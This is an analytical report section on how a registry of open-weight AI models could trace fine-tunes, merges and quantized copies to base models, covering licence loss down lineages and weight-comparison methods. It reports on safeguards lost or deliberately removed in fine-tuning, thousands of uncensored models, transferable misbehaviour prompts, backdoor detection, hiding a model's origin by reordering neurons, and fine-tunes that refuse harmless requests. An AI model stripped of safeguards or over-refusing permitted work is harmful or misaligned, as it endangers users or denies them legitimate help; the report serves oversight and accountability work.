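The release also shows a weakness in registering only roots, because DeepSeek had not trained any of the eight models from scratch. It built R1 and a sister model from DeepSeek-V3, and made the other six by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. The most popular community model in the first week, with 1 million downloads, was a quantized copy of one of the Qwen fine-tunes. A registry that listed only roots would have placed that copy under Alibaba's original Qwen model and created no new entry for DeepSeek's release.

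### The case for registering only roots

Since most fine-tunes are only one step from a root, a single correct parent link would usually connect a fine-tune to its registry entry.

Descendants can also inherit a root's flaws. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues optimised prompts to make a pretrained model misbehave. These prompts worked better on the model's fine-tunes than prompts optimised on unrelated models did. Someone who finds such a weakness in a root therefore has good reason to warn the users of its descendants, and a registry linking those descendants to the root would show whom to warn.

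Knowing the root can also help people examine a derivative. The same paper mentions a method for detecting backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. The method compares a suspect model with its base and works less well without the base model's weights.

Further training can weaken or remove a flaw, so the descendants of a flawed root may not all be affected. A warning about a root should therefore prompt a check of its descendants.

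A root's entry could even include information about derivatives that do not yet exist. Before release, a developer can deliberately try to remove a model's safeguards and then test what the altered version can do. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer has reported such a test. If registration required one, the entry would show roughly how dangerous the root's derivatives might become. It would not cover abilities that someone adds later by training on new data.

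### Safeguards lost in fine-tuning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new training data contains nothing harmful, and that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that found the same effect. The safety results in a root's entry may therefore be wrong for an ordinary customer-service or programming model fine-tuned from that root.

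Public fine-tunes vary widely in how much safety they lose. Han and Takahashi compared eight models with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. On average, the eight scored 4.9 points lower on safety. One of them was the model from which Meta had made the Instruct version, so it had never had those safeguards. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Six of the remaining seven scored 1.1 to 14.2 points lower than the Instruct model, and the seventh scored 6.2 points higher.

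In a second lineage, based on Qwen3-1.7B, the fine-tunes were on average no less safe than the original. They did worse than it mainly because they refused more harmless requests. Both samples are small, and Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so the averages may not apply to fine-tunes in general.

Medical models show a similar spread. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 of them with general-purpose counterparts. Seven had a lower rate of safety violations, and there was no significant difference overall. Fine-tuning on medical data is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model has become safer or more dangerous.

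Registering every derivative's test results would not fully solve this problem either. Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores varied widely after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A single score in a registry could mislead readers unless the developer had repeated the test and described how they ran it.

### The number of derivatives and the risk they pose

A flaw can spread to more models in a large lineage, but the number of derivatives does not measure how much harm each could do. A model trained on dangerous biological data might have no derivatives, while thousands of harmless style adapters might descend from one image generator. Neither the size law nor a good forecast of lineage growth helps a regulator tell these cases apart.

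Models whose safeguards were deliberately removed show more clearly that number and risk differ. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. Together these equal less than 2 per cent of the number of models with a recorded parent. Yet of 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models, 25 per cent were explicitly malicious.

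Figures from 10a Labs imply that roughly three quarters of these models derive from Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Qwen, so a registry of popular roots would include most of their ancestors. But the entries would describe safeguards that the derivatives no longer have, and a root's popularity would not indicate which of its many descendants to examine.

Watching only the most active developers would miss many of those who remove safeguards, since 61 per cent of them published just one model with safeguards removed. But three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, so a regulator or platform could track a large share of the copies by working with a few accounts. Removing an original would not remove its copies, which may be on other accounts and platforms.

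### Full entries for roots and short entries for some derivatives

A mixed design could require a full entry for each root and a short one for each derivative that other people have built on. Wei and colleagues' network would need about 32,100 full entries and 29,286 short ones. Together these would cover only 9 per cent of the models in the network, but every recorded derivative would have a registered parent. A regulator could reduce the number further by requiring short entries only for derivatives with, say, ten or more children.

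The short entry would name the parent, describe the changes and new training data, and give the results of any repeated safety tests. The rest would come from the parent's entry. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" for open-weight models that covers much of this, including where a model came from, how it acquired its safety training and how it behaved in tests.

*SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for finding and repairing lost safeguards, argues that the developer who fine-tuned a model is best placed to do this because they have both versions and know what changed between them. The argument is reasonable for a company adapting a model for its customers, but somebody who removed the safeguards on purpose has no reason to restore them or file an honest report.

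Popularity cannot be the only trigger for a short entry, because a dangerous derivative may have no derivatives of its own. A regulator could also require an entry whenever a derivative's safety score is more than a set amount below the original model's. With a limit of five points, two of the seven Llama fine-tunes in Han and Takahashi's audit would have needed an entry. But the rule would have missed a version whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals, because it scored only 1.9 points below the original.

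The rule should therefore also cover any model whose maker intended to remove safeguards, whatever its score. This would add few entries. In the months up to March 2026, about 11 such models appeared a day (338 a month), compared with around 200 Qwen derivatives a day. Many of their makers advertise the change in the model's name or description, which is how 10a Labs found them, so a platform could create the entries itself. Compressed copies could share the entry of the model they came from. A maker who hid the change would escape the rule unless somebody tested the model.

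## How a registry would trace a derivative to its base model

A registry that mainly lists base models can trace a derivative only through its recorded parent, and most Hugging Face models have no recorded parent. The registry could require better declarations of parentage or infer parentage from the models themselves.

### How quickly stated terms disappear

Licences give a good idea of how well information passes from a base model to its derivatives. Many developers of open-weight models use the licence to forbid uses such as surveillance or writing malware. A fine-tuned model inherits the base model's weights automatically, but the restriction stays visible only if the person who fine-tuned it repeats it.

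In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,033,781 links between parents and derivatives from the records of 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories, collected in October 2025. That is about 50 per cent more links than Wei and colleagues found in a larger snapshot, probably because Xu and colleagues also searched the text of model cards. They checked their links against GPT-5's reading of 417 repositories, and 94 per cent were correct. But where GPT-5 found no parent, their software agreed only 69 per cent of the time, so some of the extra links may be false.

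The team then followed 1,916 roots with restrictive licences to 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. The share of descendants with visible restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, the share would fall to 59 per cent of its starting value after one step, 35 per cent after two and 12 per cent after four.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public information which terms apply to a model. They counted a model as undecidable if it or any of its ancestors lacked a licence that their rules recognised. They also counted a merge as undecidable if its parents' terms conflicted and the public record did not resolve the conflict. They called all other models auditable, even those whose licences clearly conflicted with a parent's.

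Only 38 per cent of models were auditable one step from the root. (This count treats descendants differently from the half-life calculation, so it is not directly comparable with the 59 per cent.) The share was above half at some distances between two and four steps, then fell to 26 per cent at six steps and 9 per cent at seven. Xu and colleagues call seven steps the "governance horizon" because it is the first distance at which at least 80 per cent of models are undecidable. With a cut-off of 60 per cent, the horizon would have been one step.

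### The comparison with Python packages

To see whether all open ecosystems lose information like this, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, where packages list the other packages they need in a machine-readable file. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derived software to stay under the same terms, and scored the licences of the packages that depend on them from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL). The average score fell from 1 to 0.53 after one dependency step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth.

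Xu and colleagues conclude that the collapse on Hugging Face comes from how people reuse models, not from openness itself. Their comparison with packages only partly supports this. The drop at the first step is about as large for packages as for models, so the two differ mainly at later steps. The researchers also excluded packages with no identifiable licence, whereas missing licences are the main problem on Hugging Face. They acknowledge that the two measures differ, since one concerns how strict the terms are and the other whether anyone can determine them.

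### Licences that change on the way down

Some uploaders state a different licence from the parent model's. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 cases in which a model and its parent both had a licence on record, and found a change in 15 per cent. They then ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran from earlier licences to later ones, and 84 per cent did. Google's Gemma licence and several of Meta's Llama licences come early in this order, and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence comes later.

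Gemma's terms require anyone who distributes a derivative to include the original agreement. But when uploaders of Gemma derivatives change the licence, they most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms. A registry that copied only the licence on the derivative's page would sometimes record terms the uploader had no right to offer.

Merging makes it slightly more common for a model to have a permissive licence when a parent's licence restricts use. Xu and colleagues studied 3,304 merges with at least one such parent. When all the parents had restrictions, 4.5 per cent of the merges had a permissive licence, compared with 6.6 per cent when only some did. An uploader who has to choose between two parents' licences may pick the looser one. The difference remained when they compared merges with similar numbers of parents and similar lineage sizes, but they could not match the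 ages of the models well, so changing habits over time may explain some of it.

A derivative's model card is on average about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, according to Laufer and colleagues. Phrases that mark automatically generated text appear on the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not on those of merges and quantized models, which suggests that training software generates this text. The software can still help a registry, because it often records the parent's name.

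### What a platform could require

Xu and colleagues simulated three rules for models with no recognised licence. Under the first, the platform gives such a model the strictest terms found among its ancestors. Under the second, it copies terms only if all the ancestors agree, which produced almost the same results. The third is mandatory declaration. Every model must have terms, and if there are none to inherit, the platform applies a restrictive default. For each rule, the simulation applied it to a random share of the models and measured the new horizon:

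| Share of models the rule reaches | Mean horizon, inheriting the strictest terms | Mean horizon, mandatory declaration |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 7.0 steps | 7.3 steps |
| 50% | 7.0 steps | 8.5 steps |
| 75% | 8.5 steps | 19.8 steps |
| 100% | over 30 steps | over 30 steps |

Partial enforcement achieves so little because one missing licence makes the terms of all the model's descendants ambiguous. Suppose a model and three of its ancestors have no stated terms. A rule that reaches half of such models will fix all four only one time in 16, and one that reaches three quarters will do so about one time in three.

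Inheritance and mandatory declaration rules differ in how they treat lineages in which nobody has stated any terms, which Xu and colleagues call orphans. An orphan lineage has no terms to inherit, so an inheritance rule leaves it unchanged, however strictly the platform enforces the rule. Mandatory declaration gives it the default terms.

Every model in the simulation's count descends from a root with a restrictive licence, so orphan lineages can affect the result only through models with more than one parent. If somebody merges a Llama fine-tune with a model from an orphan lineage, the merge and everything built on it stay ambiguous until the second parent has licence terms. Orphans cannot be the only obstacle, because at full enforcement the inheritance rule moves the horizon beyond 30 steps without resolving any orphan lineages.

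The mean of 19.8 steps is also misleading. The paper's point estimate for that case is 9 steps, and the simulated results ranged from 8 to more than 30. If the simulation recorded every result above 30 as 31, as the paper's definition of the horizon implies, a mean of 19.8 suggests that about half the runs ended near 9 and the rest passed 30. Mandatory declaration at 75 per cent therefore works either very well or hardly at all, depending on which models it reaches.

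Another problem with the restrictive default is that the platform would attribute restrictions to developers who never stated any. The simulation counts these models as resolved, but their developers might disagree.

### How much the seven-step limit matters

Few derivatives are close to seven steps from the model at the root of their tree. In Laufer and colleagues' data, about 79 per cent of fine-tunes come directly from the root, and only 6 per cent are three or more steps below it.

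The 38 per cent at the first step matters much more, and there the simpler rule looks better than the simulation suggests. If the other 62 per cent lack only a licence, copying the parent's terms to half of them would raise the auditable share to 69 per cent. The horizon would still be seven steps, because it measures only the depth at which the problem becomes severe.

The 38 per cent figure also comes from models whose parents Xu and colleagues had already identified. A regulator with those links could look up the root's licence even if the derivative's page was blank. The licence terms are hard to recover mainly when a link is missing or wrong.

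Requiring uploaders to name the base model may not be enough. Horwitz and colleagues argue that "forcing model creators to document is doomed to fail". They compare it to computer code, which programmers agree they should document but rarely do. A new requirement would also not cover the millions of models already online. Horwitz and colleagues favour working out the missing information from the models themselves.

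### Comparing the weights of two models

A dispute in July 2025 showed why an independent check would be useful. An anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer. The two models' patterns had a correlation of 0.927, compared with a typical range of 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim. According to *modelDNA*, no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

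The usual way to compare two models is to treat each one's weights as a long list of numbers and calculate the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the cosine between a derivative and its parent stays very close to 1, whereas two models trained separately from scratch have a cosine near 0 even if they share an architecture.

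To trace a derivative, the modelDNA tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes from fixed positions in a file of about 15 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test on public models with well-documented origins, the tool picked the right parent for all 13 derivatives and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with wrong parents.

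Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat a simple comparison by reordering its neurons. The model then behaves exactly as before, but its weights are in different places. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this problem by multiplying together the matrices that lead into and out of a block of neurons:

M = W_out × W_in

Reordering the neurons shuffles the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out in the same way, so their product does not change. In any trained network of this type, the product partly resembles the identity matrix, whatever the network's ancestry. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract that part and compare what is left. In their tests, this method perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models, including small language models of about 30 million parameters. It also correctly sorted ten public models with the Llama 2 architecture into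 three descendants of Llama 2 and seven that other developers had trained independently.

Such a score is the same whichever model comes first in the comparison, so it can show that two models are related but not which is the parent.

### Deciding which model is the parent

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) determines the direction of descent using a third model from the same family, called a witness. When two developers fine-tune the same parent for different purposes, their changes to its weights, *u* and *v*, are usually almost perpendicular, because there are billions of weights and the two training runs are largely unrelated.

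From one of the children, the parent lies in direction −*u* and the other child in direction *v* − *u*. These directions are similar because both include −*u*. If *u* and *v* are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is 0 from the parent and 1/√2, or about 0.71, from the child. To decide which of two models is the parent, Li and colleagues calculate the cosine from each and choose the one with the lower value.

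In a test on 176 language models in 16 families, the average cosine was 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child. With a single witness, the method got the direction right 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74 to 77 per cent for two earlier methods. Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4 per cent. The method found the root in 15 of the 16 families and a variant found it in all 16, compared with three for the earlier methods.

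The rule can fail when a child has changed much less than the witness. It works if the cosine between *u* and *v* is less than half the ratio of *u*'s length to *v*'s. If the child changed a tenth as much as the witness, a cosine above 0.05 reverses the answer.

The test was also easier than a registry's task would be. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from Hugging Face's records, which a registry would want to check, and nearly all the families consisted of a root and its direct derivatives. The method's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two kinds of pair) was only 82 per cent when distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs. A registry would need to make that distinction to tell whether a developer had started from Qwen2.5-7B or from its fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

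### Inferring parentage from behaviour

When a company offers a model only through an online service, nobody outside the company can inspect its weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* instead infers lineage from the probabilities that a model assigns to given texts. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the text it was trained on, and models later fine-tuned from it inherit most of that increase.

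Suppose someone fine-tunes a root model on mathematics, and someone else fine-tunes the result on summaries. The final model assigns higher probabilities than the root to both kinds of text, but it differs from its parent only on summaries. The method therefore looks for pairs of models in which one is better than the other on exactly one task and no worse on the rest, and assembles the most plausible pairs into a tree.

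The researchers tested the method on 25 small trees they had built, each with seven or nine models. The better of its two versions identified the right parent for 84 per cent of models when it had the actual training examples. With similar examples that had not been used in training, neither version exceeded 56 per cent. Both need a complete list of the models and tasks in the tree, and neither can handle merged models.

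The figures look less impressive when compared with simply guessing that the root is every model's parent. That guess would be right for 32 per cent of the models in these trees, but for about 79 per cent of the fine-tunes in Laufer and colleagues' data. The method may do better on real family trees because they have fewer generations, but it would have to beat 79 per cent to be useful. Comparing weights is the better choice for open-weight models, since anyone can read their weights.

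### Merges, distillation and false claims

Merges are harder to trace because they resemble several models at once. Given a list of likely parents, modelDNA can estimate how much each contributed. The developer of Monarch-7B, a merge of three Mistral derivatives, published shares of 36, 34 and 30 per cent, and the tool's estimates were 37, 35 and 29. But when the list for a descendant of Monarch-7B omitted Monarch-7B itself, the tool attributed 44 per cent of the descendant to a grandparent. A registry could therefore misidentify a merge's parents if one of them is missing from its database.

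Weight comparisons cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", because the student inherits none of the teacher's weights. *AttnDiff* (2026) gives the example of FuseLLM-7b, which combines the behaviour of three models. Comparing weights gave a similarity of 0.9997 with Llama 2 but almost zero with the other two. The paper's method, which compares attention patterns, gave about 0.8 for each of those two.

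DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on outputs from R1. A registry based on weights would trace them to Qwen and Llama but omit R1, their teacher. It could include a field for teachers, but would have to rely on developers to fill it in. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tries to identify teachers from a student's outputs, but warns that most leading language models may already have been distilled from one another. If so, a student would resemble several possible teachers.

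Some people will also lie about parentage. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two kinds of fraud. A developer may conceal that a model comes from someone else's, or may falsely claim to have made the parent of a successful model. A false claim of parentage is hard to refute if the claimant presents a close relative of the true parent, such as its grandparent. The paper's test builds an extra model from the difference between the supposed parent's weights and the child's, then checks whether the supposed parent's responses match those of the child and the extra model combined.

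A false accusation could do real damage, so modelDNA reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent" with a given origin, and gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. It made no false matches in 107 comparisons, which is encouraging but does not establish that errors are rare enough for use on a whole platform, because the true error rate could still be almost 3 per cent. Even at one error per thousand comparisons, checking all 1.87 million unconnected Hugging Face models against the 37 base models in the tool's database would produce about 69,000 false matches.

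Checking a random sample would take far less work and could also show whether about 98 per cent of the unconnected models are undocumented derivatives, as Simon's model requires. Checking 1,000 models at two minutes each would take about 33 hours. If 95 per cent were derivatives, the sampling error would be less than 1.5 percentage points either way. The database covers only language models at present, so it would first need more base models.

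### What an entry would have to contain

Several existing formats include parts of a suitable registry entry. Wang and Iranzad (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, propose a machine-readable "unified model record" that links each model to those it came from. A developer whose model inherits most of its design from another would have much less to write.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what an inventory of an AI system's components should contain. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), the list includes identifiers, licences, dependencies and model lineage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the inventory would also describe how each model's weights were produced. The list is voluntary and meant for whole AI systems, but a registry that used the same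 fields would save companies from entering the information twice.

To trace derivatives, a registry entry needs at least four things. Monarch-7B shows what they might look like for a merge:

| Field | Contents | Monarch-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | A short code calculated from each weight file | One code per file |
| Parents | Any number of models, each with its own hash | Three fine-tunes |
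| Type of derivation | Fine-tune, adapter, quantization or merge | Merge, with shares of 36, 34 and 30 per cent |
| Source of the information | Declared or inferred, with the method and score if inferred | Declared by the developer; modelDNA's estimates agree to within about one point |

The hash identifies exactly which model the entry describes. A repository's name is not enough, because the owner can replace the files and keep the same name. OpenSSF, an open-source software security group, already has a format that lists the hash of every file in a model and adds the publisher's digital signature, so anyone can check that a downloaded copy is complete and unaltered.

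A registry cannot identify a derivative from its hash, because changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Even saving the same weights at a different precision changes it. The registry entry therefore has to name the parents separately, and it should identify them by their hashes so that the link still works if somebody renames or deletes a parent's repository.

A registry must let developers list several parents, so that they can record every parent of a merge. Developers of root models should have to state that there is no parent. An empty field would then mean that the parent is unknown, whereas on Hugging Face it can also mean that the model has no parent.

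A regulator can use the type of derivation to decide what to check. A quantized copy probably behaves much like its parent, while a fine-tune may have lost its parent's safeguards. The type of derivation is harder to infer reliably than the parent. For example, the modelDNA tool labelled one lightly fine-tuned Llama 2 model a quantized copy, because its weights had hardly changed and its developer had saved them in a different number format.

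Recording whether each link was declared by the uploader or inferred from the weights lets people judge how far to trust it. If the uploader names Llama as the parent but the weights match Qwen, the registry should keep both links and ask the uploader to explain, since either could be wrong. Researchers could also measure lineages with declared links alone and again with inferred links added, to see how much of the apparent concentration depends on which uploaders declare a parent.
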